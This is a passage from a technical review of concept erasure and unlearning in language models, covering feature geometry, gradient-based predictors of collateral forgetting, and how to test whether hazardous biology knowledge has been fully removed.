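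When Leask and colleagues matched features between SAEs, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to call two features similar in GPT-2, but only 0.4 in Gemma. They recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing one that suits the task. For erasure, searching the SAEs of every size would be safer, since each may contain related features that the others lack.

### Which distance?

All these studies measure distance with the ordinary, or raw, cosine:

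cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

This treats every direction in the activation space alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. The whitened cosine first rescales the space so that the variance is equal in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, it is

cos_w(u, v) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The raw cosine between two vectors can differ greatly from their cosine after each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The vectors u = (3, 1) and v = (3, −1) have a raw cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so they look like close neighbours. Rescaling turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

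The relevant figure depends on the erasure method. An ordinary projection that deletes u shortens v to 60% of its length, as the raw cosine predicts. LEACE works in whitened coordinates, and if u and v are the differences between class averages for two labels, using it to erase the first label does not hurt a linear probe for the second. Ordinary projection would therefore damage the related concept in the same model where LEACE would leave it intact.

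Large variation unrelated to meaning can also hide a relationship. Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for parallel arrows between countries and their capitals, such as from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern, but at first the arrows did not line up well. In the earliest layer, the differences between words varied most along a direction that mainly reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other names. The arrows became much closer to parallel after the researchers removed directions like this one.

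A proof from August 2026 shows how much can depend on the choice of coordinates. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, consider a representation made of two independent random numbers, S and N, each following a bell curve. The concept to erase is whether S is positive. They compare the original coordinates (S, N) with new ones:

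(S + aN, N)

Here a is any nonzero constant. This change loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S. The eraser works like INLP, deleting one probe's direction at a time until a new probe can't detect the concept.

In the original coordinates, the probe uses only the first number. Deleting that direction leaves N, which carries no information about S, so the eraser stops after one step. In the new coordinates, the best probe has to subtract a times the second number, so its direction is (1, −a). Deleting this leaves only what lies along the perpendicular direction (a, 1), which is proportional to

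a(S + aN) + N = aS + (1 + a²)N

S is still present after the first step. When a = 1, what remains is proportional to S + 2N, and its sign matches the sign of S about 65% of the time. The eraser therefore needs a second step, which deletes the only remaining dimension and so removes N too. The number of steps has risen from one to two although the information is the same. LEACE would need only one step in either case, because it would subtract S from the first coordinate and leave N intact.

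The leftover signal shrinks as a approaches zero, so in practice an eraser may stop after one step when a is small. Jin and colleagues tested this with a similar procedure that erased an angle. It stopped after one step in all 20 runs when a was 0 or 0.25, but took at least two steps in every run at the tested values between 0.5 and 2. INLP's 20 rounds on parts of speech in BERT therefore do not show how many directions BERT uses for them.

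The cosine between two directions also depends on the choice of coordinates. Unless the directions lie on the same line, an invertible change of coordinates can give them any angle between 0° and 180°. Two models could therefore contain exactly the same information about anthrax and flu, but the cosine between the anthrax and flu directions could be 0.9 in one model and 0 in the other.

The whitened cosine avoids this problem because it stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, as long as Σ is recalculated afterwards. Jin and colleagues caution, however, that whitening is still a choice of geometry and not a privileged measure of meaning. The whitened cosine also depends on the texts used to estimate Σ. Two concepts might be nearly perpendicular if Σ is estimated from general web pages and much closer if it is estimated from biology papers.

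## Why training places related concepts near or far apart

Training places the features for two concepts near or far apart partly according to how often they occur together in the training texts. Frequent co-occurrence pushes features apart according to one account and pulls them together according to another. Both accounts appear to be right under different conditions, depending mainly on how much capacity the network has to represent features.

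### Interference as a cost

Elhage and colleagues studied networks small enough to draw. Each network receives a list x of feature values, most of them zero, compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, training amounts to minimising

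sum over i of Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + sum over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum falls when the network represents more features at full length. The right-hand sum is the cost of interference, which is zero only if all the directions are perpendicular.

Because of the ReLU, some overlap causes no error. Suppose features A and B point in opposite directions, both with length 1, and b is zero. When only A is active, with a strength of 1, the output for B is ReLU(−1) = 0, which is correct. When both are active with a strength of 1, both outputs are ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the network misses both features. Opposite directions therefore cause no error if the features never occur together, but a large average error if they often do.

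The trained networks behaved accordingly. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, the features in a pair ended up perpendicular if they always occurred together and opposite each other if they never did. With three pairs of co-occurring features, two dimensions were too few for this, and the features in each pair ended up side by side. When features were active more often, which makes interference add more to the loss, each pair merged into the single direction (a + b)/√2, and the network could no longer distinguish the two features. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network on two groups of ten co-occurring features in ten dimensions. The features within each group were nearly perpendicular, so the overlap was between the groups.

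If language models worked only in this way, training would separate related concepts, since they tend to occur in the same texts. Erasing anthrax would spare other diseases and damage some unrelated subject that never comes up alongside it. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of overlap between unrelated concepts, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, incidental. They contrast it with structural overlap, where concepts such as the days of the week share dimensions because they are related. A cosine alone does not show which kind of overlap it measures.

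### Interference as help

Language models do contain clusters of related features, such as the one around the Golden Gate Bridge. To explain these clusters, Prieto and colleagues replaced the invented features with real word statistics. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words, and recorded with a one or a zero whether each word appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the same kind of network to compress each block's list of ones and zeros into m numbers and rebuild the list from them.

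Before the ReLU, the output for word i is

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + sum over j ≠ i of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, the presence of "December" raises the output for "Christmas". This is an error in a text that mentions only December, but it helps in a text that mentions both. When "Christmas" was the only word present, the network gave it an output of about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out blocks that contained the word, interference from other words improved the output. A negative bᵢ and the ReLU suppressed most of the false alarms.

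Helpful interference also lets the network use smaller weights. Suppose the word lists vary in only m independent ways. A network without a ReLU can then rebuild them perfectly, and if fᵢ is measured from its average, the interference for word i is exactly

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ

Other words supply whatever the word's own signal lacks. In this arrangement, the squared lengths of all the word directions add up to m, compared with about 10,000 if every word needs a direction of length 1. With m = 200, the average squared length is 0.02, so on average 98% of a word's output comes from other words. Real text fits this ideal only approximately, but a tight bottleneck allows few other arrangements. Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours the same solution because its penalty is much smaller.

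Prieto and colleagues found distinct clusters for verbs, proper names, sports and other categories at m = 200. The clusters were weaker at m = 800 but returned with weight decay. The researchers judged this by eye from two-dimensional maps of the word directions, which can make groups look more separate than they are, and gave no measure of clustering. They did measure the overlap among the months and among the Roman numerals. As m increased, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular while those for the numerals still overlapped, so a single network can separate one family of related words and cluster another.

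A smaller experiment by Prieto and colleagues connects these results to the earlier toy models. They trained networks that differed only in their number of dimensions on the same data, 12 features that co-occurred in a ring, as months do. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, where neighbours were features that often co-occurred. Those with six to ten dimensions put features in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

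Words that the 200-dimensional network rebuilt badly still appeared in sensible clusters, with medical terms near other medical terms. A rare concept can therefore be placed near related concepts even though the network stores little that is specific to it. If a feature is close to known hazardous ones, an engineer planning an erasure has reason to test how much information the model stores about that concept, but the closeness doesn't show that it stores much.

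### Removing a parent and keeping its children

Many related concepts belong to a common category, and an engineer might hope to erase them all by deleting the category's direction. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that whatever distinguishes a child concept from its parent is perpendicular to the parent. For example,

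(dog − mammal)·mammal = 0

The argument starts from the premise that a direction that changes a bird into a fish should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal. Park and colleagues checked the prediction in Google's Gemma model, under a particular choice of coordinates, for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured the same pattern in image and language models. On average, a child had a cosine of about 0.72 with its parent. The difference vector, child minus parent, had a cosine of about 0 with the parent, and the difference vectors of two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30.

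These averages are enough to work out what a deletion would do to a typical family. Let p be the parent, and write the two children as p + d₁ and p + d₂, each with length 1. Since d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular to p, the length of p is 0.72 and the length of each difference is √(1 − 0.72²) = 0.69. The cosine between the children is then

0.72² − 0.30 × 0.69² = 0.37

The table gives the length that each vector keeps when an ordinary projection deletes one direction.

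| Direction deleted | Mammal | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal (p) | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| Dog (p + d₁) | 69% | 0% | 93% |
| What distinguishes dogs (d₁) | 100% | 72% | 98% |

Deleting "mammal" leaves dogs and cats exactly as far apart as before, because the parent cancels out of the difference between them:

(p + d₁) − (p + d₂) = d₁ − d₂

The angle between them widens from 68° to 107°. If the noise stays the same, a probe can distinguish them as easily as before the deletion. Later layers that detect dogs, cats and the other children could also infer that the text is about a mammal. This may partly explain why image models could still draw cars and buses after researchers erased "vehicle", although those methods edited weights rather than deleting a direction from the activations.

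Erasing the whole family means deleting the children's differences as well as the parent, which takes roughly one more dimension per child. Deleting d₁ alone erases dogs with the least damage to other concepts. It leaves the parent intact and cats almost unchanged, and a text about dogs then looks like a text about an unspecified mammal.

The perpendicular pattern is weaker evidence about how models organise categories than it seems. If a researcher computes a parent's vector as the average of its children's vectors, the differences between the children and the parent add up to zero, so their average dot product with the parent is zero whatever the data. If there are k children and their differences are equally long, the average cosine between the differences must also be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children. Shang and colleagues represent each concept by the average of its members,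 so averaging could produce some of their pattern if the members of "mammal" include dogs and cats. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of Park and colleagues' work, objects that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The table holds whatever the explanation, because the effect of a projection depends only on the angles.

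A single direction per category is also a simplification. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) points out that Park and colleagues examined only the final layer's output vectors and only single-token concepts. It reports that in the middle layers of four language models, information about which parent a concept belongs to occupied about 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. The dimensions for places differed from those for organisms.

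### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that a hierarchy can appear in a model's geometry without any special mechanism for categories. They begin with word2vec, a well-known word-embedding model. In the ideal case, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is approximately

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

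where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur near each other and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. The value is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts.

Their main assumption is that Mᵢⱼ depends on the number of steps s between the words in WordNet, and falls as s increases. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted

f(s) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235s)

so every extra step multiplies the dot product by about 0.29. This gives a cosine of 0.29 between parent and child ("animal" and "bird"), 0.085 between siblings ("bird" and "fish"), and 0.007 between cousins ("bird" and "flower"). Random directions in the 2,048 dimensions that they used have a typical cosine of 0.022. In this idealised model, a search outwards from "bird" would find its parent and siblings, but could not distinguish its cousins from unrelated words.

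Some of the orthogonality now follows from counting steps. "Bird" and "fish" are both one step from "animal", so

(bird − fish)·animal = f(1) − f(1) = 0

"Bird" and "fish" are also both three steps from "plant", so their difference is perpendicular to "plant" as well. Park and colleagues propose that (bird − animal)·animal = 0, but whether this holds depends on what "animal" stands for. If it stands for the single word, the product equals f(1) − f(0), which is negative and corresponds to a cosine of about −0.6. The product is zero if "animal" stands for the average of "bird" and "fish".

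Nava and Wyart also prove that broad distinctions account for more variation than narrow ones. Apart from one direction that reflects only how general a word is, the direction of greatest variation separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The proof relies on symmetry, since swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged. The main directions can therefore be chosen to contrast one branch with the other. Bigger branches contribute more words to the contrast and so more variation. With the fitted decay, the variance along the plant–animal direction is about 1.5 times that along the bird–fish direction.

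Word2vec keeps only as many of these directions as it has dimensions, starting with the largest, so a model with too few dimensions would lose the finest distinctions first. Nava and Wyart found the predicted order in word2vec across many parts of WordNet, and a similar pattern in the output vectors of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. If the same holds for specialised knowledge, a small model might give two closely related bacteria almost the same vector, so erasing one would also erase the other. A larger model could give them distinct vectors, and erasing one would then leave its knowledge of the other intact.

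Two words can have similar vectors even if they rarely occur together. In word2vec, each word's vector is a linear function of its row in M, which records how strongly the word is associated with every other word. Once the model drops the finest distinctions, two words can end up close because they occur with the same other words, as two spellings of a name might.

### Different training runs

If co-occurrence determines the arrangement, training the same network again on the same data should reproduce it, and weaker co-occurrence should make it vary more between training runs. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had fewer dimensions than classes, so the classes' directions had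 to overlap.

In one condition, evidence for different classes appeared independently. In another, it appeared in linked pairs, and in a third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together. For each condition, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points. They computed the cosines between all the class directions in each network, then correlated these cosines for every pair of networks.

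| Co-occurrence in the data | 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Linked pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Without co-occurrence, two classes that were close in one network could be far apart in another. Linked classes became perpendicular, as the toy models predict, but the rest of the arrangement still varied. The ring fixed nearly all of the arrangement except its overall rotation, which does not affect the cosines.

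Real language seems to be closer to the ring. Shang and colleagues compared pairs of language models after rotating one to match the other. The vector from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between the two models, compared with nearly zero for untrained networks. Overlaps that come from strong patterns in text should therefore reappear in newly trained models. Incidental overlaps between unrelated concepts may not, so an engineer would have to check every new model for collateral damage from them.

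Image classifiers complicate this account. Stevinson and colleagues trained several on photographs that each belong to one of ten classes, so the classes never occur together. Different training runs still produced similar arrangements, with cats closer to dogs. They attribute this to the network confusing classes that look alike. Related classes were close only while the network had trouble telling them apart. When the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was nearly perfect and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs.

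### When the task sets the distances

The computation a network has to perform can also shape its geometry. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the compass direction between pairs of large US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network still learned the cities' positions on the map, and a linear probe almost perfectly predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on (R² = 0.98). Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the feature-space directions for these coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

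A language model probably contains both kinds of structure, and Prieto and colleagues leave separating them to future work. For most topics, though, the best-supported influence on distance is which words and ideas occur together or in similar contexts. The mathematics does not depend on how dangerous a concept is or what someone could use it for. News reports about the 2001 attacks might place anthrax near the US postal service. Two toxins equally useful to an attacker could be far apart if specialists in different fields write about them in different terms. An engineer who erased one would then have to find the other without relying on distance.

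## What decides which other concepts an erasure changes

An engineer who can't rely on distance needs another way to predict which related concepts an erasure will affect and which unrelated ones it will damage. Researchers have tried using closeness in meaning, closeness in feature space, explicit links between facts (such as those in a knowledge graph), and similarity of training gradients, which is the only one of these predictors that follows directly from how training works.

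### One step of training

The rule that a small step of gradient ascent on example x changes the error on example y by about η g(x)·g(y) comes from expanding y's error, L, around the old weights θ:

L(y, θ + ηg(x)) = L(y, θ) + η g(x)·g(y) + terms in η² and higher powers

If η is small, the later terms hardly matter. The error on x itself rises by about η‖g(x)‖², so the spillover as a share of the intended effect is

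cos(g(x), g(y)) × ‖g(y)‖ / ‖g(x)‖

The gradients' length therefore matters as well as their direction. If y's gradient is three times as long as x's, the error on y rises 60% as much as the error on x even at a cosine of 0.2. Gradients shrink as the model gives an answer higher probability, so an erasure can damage a partly learned fact more than a well-learned one.

A retain loss subtracts a second term. If training also lowers the error on a retain set R, with weight λ, the error on y changes by

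η[g(x)·g(y) − λ g(R)·g(y)]

A concept that nobody put in the retain set gets protection only if its gradient overlaps with g(R).

The same algebra connects gradients to feature space. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. Let h be the activation that enters one of these matrices, and e the error signal, which measures how the model's error responds to the matrix's output. For a single token, the gradient for the matrix is ehᵀ, so its contribution to the dot product is

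(h(x)·h(y)) × (e(x)·e(y))

The full dot product sums these terms over every matrix and every pair of tokens. Closeness in feature space determines only the first factor in each term. Two examples with nearly identical activations have no effect on each other through a given matrix if their error signals are perpendicular. If the signals are opposed, unlearning one example improves the model on the other. This probably explains the odd cases Qin and colleagues found. "DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "DiCaprio is not a citizen of" produce similar activations, and the model completes both with the same country, so both factors are large. The English and Chinese versions of a fact require different words, so their error signals can differ even where their activations are close.

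### Email addresses

*PrivUn*, the April 2026 study of personal details from the Enron emails, tested these predictions. It turned each detail into a question of the form "Tell me the [type of detail] of [person]" and applied 19 unlearning methods to a model trained on the emails and some news articles. Each method targeted only some of the details, usually 20% or 50%, and the study also measured what happened to the rest.

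Forgetting spread to details that weren't targeted. Before unlearning, the model gave 14.5% of the details when asked directly. After gradient ascent on a fifth of them, it gave 0.49% of the targeted details and 0.43% of the others. A little fine-tuning reversed most of this forgetting. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, the model gave 54.3% of the targeted details and 54.7% of the others, compared with 13.1% for a reference model given similar fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the rate by more than 50 percentage points for 15 of the 19 methods. With RMU, the rate after fine-tuning was only about 20%, but the model's score on questions about the news articles fell from 27.4 to 8.4.

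Some untargeted details still lost much more than others. The researchers defined a forgetting score for each one:

log P(detail, original model) − log P(detail, unlearned model)

They then computed three measures of association between each untargeted detail and the targeted ones. The gradient measure was the dot product of the detail's gradient with the average gradient of the targeted details. The representation measure was the average cosine between the detail's activations and those of the targeted details. For the relational measure, they used personalised PageRank, which scores how easily a random walk through the network of senders and recipients gets from one person to another.

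The gradient measure had a correlation of 0.73 with forgetting after gradient ascent, so it accounts for about 53% of the variation. After NPO, the correlation was 0.55. Activations at the embedding layer had no meaningful correlation with forgetting. A correlation appeared around layer 16 of 28 and peaked at 0.36 in the last layer, where it accounts for about 13% of the variation. The email network predicted almost none of the forgetting. These correlations come only from gradient ascent and NPO, so they may not hold for the other 17 methods.

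The comparison also favours gradients slightly, because the gradient measure includes length while the representation measure uses only the angle. A detail with a long gradient is easy to change regardless of what it is related to. Repeating the analysis with the cosine between gradients would show how much of the 0.73 comes from length.

In another experiment, which provides stronger evidence than a correlation, the researchers unlearned only the tenth of the details in the forget set whose gradients best matched the set's average. After fine-tuning, the model gave 32% of the details, about the same as when they had unlearned a random half. Choosing details by gradient therefore changed how far the forgetting spread.

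Every question in the Enron experiment has the same form, which may be why forgetting affected almost all of them. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes an earlier finding that unlearning most affects questions whose syntax is similar to that of the forgotten ones. For example, making a model forget when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born can change its answer to when Donald Trump was born. Sentence form also mattered in the relearning experiments of Yoon and colleagues. But since all the Enron questions share the same form, it can't explain why forgetting affected some details more than others.

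### Facts that depend on each other

These results for isolated personal details may not apply to science. You can infer almost nothing about an email address from who wrote to whom, so the email network's failure is unsurprising. The links between a bacterium, its toxin and the treatment are much more informative.

Gradient similarity does seem to predict whether an edit carries over to the facts it implies. Qin and colleagues edited facts such as DiCaprio's citizenship and tested whether implied facts, such as the language he speaks, changed accordingly. The success of these changes had a correlation of up to 0.85 with the cosine between the facts' gradients. However, the data points formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and two clusters can produce a high correlation even if the gradients predict little within each. The researchers found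 no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. Gradients may therefore not predict unintended changes, or those facts may have changed too little for a correlation to appear.

Su and colleagues showed that meaning alone can predict damage to connected knowledge. They trained simple models to predict how much unlearning one set of Wikipedia passages would harm another, using 80 features such as text length and the distance between the two sets' average text embeddings. This distance was the most informative feature. They tested the predictions on subjects left out of the training, and on Llama 3.1 8B the rank correlations between predicted and actual damage were:

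| Unlearning method | Features of the average embeddings only | All 80 features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL (self-distillation) | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Elsewhere the paper reports 0.93 for gradient ascent under the same kind of test, so the exact strength of the correlation is uncertain. These correlations can't be compared directly with the 0.73 from *PrivUn* because Su and colleagues predicted average damage to whole sets of passages, which smooths out differences between individual facts. They also deliberately gave their predictors no gradients.

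There is also some evidence that closeness in feature space matters. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples closer to the forget set in the model's representations lost more after unlearning. In *GONE*, the retained facts had answers more than three links away from the forgotten answer in a knowledge graph. After unlearning, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.85 for the quarter of these facts whose activations were least like those of the forgotten facts, and 0.75 for the most similar quarter. There is no comparison with probabilities before unlearning, so the model may have known the most similar quarter less well from the start. But the difference does suggest that unlearning can affect facts that are far from the forgotten one in a knowledge graph if the model represents them similarly.

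### Entities that share directions

In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether shared directions can spread damage between concepts that don't seem related. They put the names of many entities into the same set of prompts and averaged the activations on each name at every layer. They whitened the activations because raw ones lie in a narrow cone, where almost any two look similar. They counted two entities as linked if the cosine similarity between their whitened activations was at least 0.9 in any layer.

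They then unlearned entities linked to a test group that they left out of the forget set. They did this with gradient ascent and NPO, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for general, medical and social topics. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the results were:

| Entities unlearned | Fall in score, test group | Fall in score, unrelated entities |
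|---|---|---|
| Linked to the test group | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

In the worst case, the test group's score fell from 0.850 to 0.281, while the score for the entities being unlearned fell less, from 0.787 to 0.382. The damaged models often answered fluently but described the wrong thing. One called Australia a science fiction film and the military a first-person shooter game. The random control matched the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so weaker forgetting could explain part of the difference.

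The linked names had little spelling in common, with an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 10,078 pairs. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.66, which Li and colleagues call moderate. Without a figure for random pairs, it is hard to say how unrelated the linked names were.

It is also unclear how well the 0.9 threshold reflects the facts the model has stored. In 30 pairs that Li and colleagues examined more closely, the whitened cosine was 0.9996 for the name alone, but it averaged only 0.26 when the name appeared in a question about the entity, compared with 0.13 for unlinked pairs. The near-perfect match may reflect how the model processes a bare name more than the stored facts.

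Repairing the damage partly restored what had been erased. Li and colleagues retrained the model on the damaged entities while continuing to push down the erased ones, and added a penalty for any positive cosine between the two. They also removed from each update the part that would help the erased entities. If g(v) is the gradient for restoring the damaged entities and g(u) the one for restoring the erased entities, the update uses

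g(v) − max(0, g(v)·g(u) / ‖g(u)‖²) g(u)

In the worst case above, the damaged entities regained 88% of what they had lost, and the erased entities regained 19%. On general knowledge in Llama after NPO, the erased entities regained 54%. The penalty on shared directions seems to limit this recovery. In a separate comparison, leaving it out raised the erased entities' score after repair from 0.367 to 0.450, while the damaged entities' score hardly changed (0.817 compared with 0.800).

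### When the spread stops

The first-order formula describes a single step, but both gradients change over a training run. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting can stop spreading partway through the run. They invented 12 people with ten private facts each, and paired every private fact with another fact from which the model could infer it. For example, the model could infer that a patient has diabetes from his need for regular insulin. They taught both sets of facts to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, then used gradient ascent on the private facts alone.

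At first the model also forgot the companion facts, although they were not in the forget set. After about eight passes through the data, its recall of them stopped declining. Wang and colleagues explain that, until the model has forgotten the target fact, each update has a component along the companion fact's gradient, in proportion to the cosine between the two gradients. Once the model has forgotten the target, the target's gradient no longer points to where the fact was stored, and the overlap disappears. The plateau could also come from their metric, which measures forgetting by how much the model's wording overlaps with the correct answer. Even a wrong answer shares some words with the correct one, which could keep the score from falling further.

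If this explanation is correct, training for longer is a poor way to extend an erasure to related facts. Gradient ascent keeps changing the weights after the model has forgotten the target, but those changes no longer affect the related facts and may damage something else. NPO's updates shrink as the model forgets, so its spillover should shrink too.

UIPE instead goes further in the direction that worked. If v is the total change in the weights up to a chosen point, it sets the weights to

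θ + (1 + α)v

where α is a positive number chosen by trial. On the invented people, this made the model forget more of both the private facts and their companions, at a small cost in general ability. On TOFU, it helped most when the task was to forget two authors and much less when it was to forget 20. To a first approximation, it multiplies every change by 1 + α, including unwanted ones, so it widens an erasure without choosing where. Large values of α made gradient ascent worse.

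The companion facts also made the targeted private facts harder to erase. A model forgot the private facts more thoroughly if it had never learned the companion facts or if it unlearned both sets together. Spillover onto facts that imply the target is therefore useful, and the stall leaves the erasure incomplete.

### Facts with many connections

A fact that appears alongside many others might be hard to remove, because the model can reach it in many ways, or easy to remove, because deleting any of the others affects it too. Shah, Hu and Le's *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2026) found both patterns, depending on the method. They built one network of 1,296 people, places and things that appear together in the Harry Potter books, and another of 1,550 from Wikipedia articles about US senators. They scored each question by the entities it named, giving more weight to those close to the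 network's main figures.

They then unlearned each subject in four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, using two methods. WHP trains the model to replace specific answers with generic ones. The other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained text. These are the correlations between a question's score and how often the model answered it correctly:

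| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The sign changed in all eight combinations of subject and model. The gradient argument can explain this. With many forget examples, the change in a fact y is proportional to the sum of the dot products g(xᵢ)·g(y). A fact that shares people and events with many passages has many positive terms in this sum, so gradient ascent suppresses it more than an isolated fact. Shah and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of shared parameters. But the effect is small, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

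They also rewrote questions to name more entities without changing what was asked. After WHP, this raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69%, but after gradient ascent it lowered the share from 13% to 4%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that connectedness causes the difference, but only the prompt changed, not the fact in question. Extra names give a WHP model more clues. They may also make the question more similar to the forget set, which would lower accuracy in a model trained to assign low probability to Harry Potter text. The result is a good reason to test an erasure with several wordings, but it is weaker evidence about how the model stores well-connected facts.

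### Comparing the predictors on hazardous knowledge

Gradient similarity is the best-supported predictor for isolated personal details, where it clearly beat the alternatives and also worked for choosing what to unlearn. It is probably the best predictor for facts that imply one another too, although that evidence comes from edits, not erasures. For whole subjects, distance between texts ranks the likely damage reasonably well and takes far less compute. Whitened activations can flag at-risk pairs of entities that a search by meaning would miss. Explicit links help only when they reflect what appears together in the training text.

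Hazardous biology is connected knowledge, and none of these studies compares all four predictors on it. RippleBench has most of what this comparison needs, because its questions cover many distances from WMDP's topics. Researchers could take the questions that a model answers correctly before unlearning and compute each question's similarity to the forget set in meaning, in activations (raw and whitened) and in gradients, along with its distance in a network of topics that appear together. They could then unlearn WMDP's biology with several methods and record the change in the log-probability of each correct answer, which is a more sensitive measure than whether the model answers correctly.

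The predictors will often agree, because texts about similar subjects tend to produce similar activations and gradients. The most informative questions are the ones where they disagree, such as a question about a closely related bacterium whose gradient is almost perpendicular to the forget set's, or one on an unrelated subject whose gradient overlaps heavily with it. All the questions should have the same form, so that differences in wording aren't mistaken for differences in subject. The gradient for the forget set has to come from the loss that the method uses. For RMU, this is the distance between activations and a random vector, and the gradient of the ordinary training loss could point in a quite different direction.

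Results for neighbouring topics need to be reported separately from general scores. *RA²* (2026) studies how to protect abilities close to WMDP's forget set. In that paper, one change of settings lowered a measure of those abilities from 41.8% to 37.0% but left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

The researchers should also repeat the measurements at several points during training. If the first-order argument is right, gradients computed beforehand will predict the early damage best and become less accurate as the model forgets. An engineer could then use them to choose a forget set, but would have to recompute them to know what later steps are changing.

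## How to test whether an erasure is complete

Evaluators need a written statement of what an erasure should remove before they can judge whether it is complete. Without one, two evaluators can reach opposite verdicts from the same results, as they can with RippleBench's curves.

### Setting the scope

Experts in the subject should write the statement before anyone examines the model, starting from the harm to be prevented. If the harm is that the model might help an untrained person turn a bacterium into a weapon, a microbiologist can work out which concepts matter, including some that a search for "anthrax" would miss.

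The forget set can't replace this statement. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* points out that a sample does not uniquely specify the concept behind it. Fifty texts about anthrax could be a sample of texts about anthrax, *Bacillus* species or livestock diseases.

Researchers draw the boundary between knowledge to erase and knowledge to keep differently, even when they use the same benchmark. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) counts MMLU's virology questions as knowledge that a model should keep after unlearning WMDP. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) leaves virology out of its measure of harmless biology because the subject overlaps too much with WMDP's topics. A method that destroyed a model's knowledge of virology would therefore score lower in the first evaluation but not in the second. A separate list of disputed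 concepts, with its own reported results, would make this difference visible.

Experts should draw the boundary first, because engineers who have already seen the model's scores will be tempted to draw it where their method happened to stop. The experts will still miss things. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect the target to need several rounds of adjustment as people discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. Each revised scope needs a new sample of test concepts, since an engineer who has seen the old sample can train against it.

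### Drawing the sample

Evaluators who think that erasure must cover related concepts will want to test concepts outside the forget set. They can look for candidates using several measures of distance: meaning, links in a knowledge graph, whitened activations, SAE features and gradients. Each measure will miss some candidates that the others find. The experts, rather than any measure of distance, then decide what belongs in the scope by sorting the candidates into the lists. Evaluators divide the concepts that should be erased into two groups, those near the forget set by at least one measure and those far from it by all of them, and draw a random sample from each.

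Random sampling allows a claim about concepts that nobody tested. Let p be the share of the scope that is still intact. If evaluators draw n concepts at random from a large scope, the chance that all of them are gone is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest share that is compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

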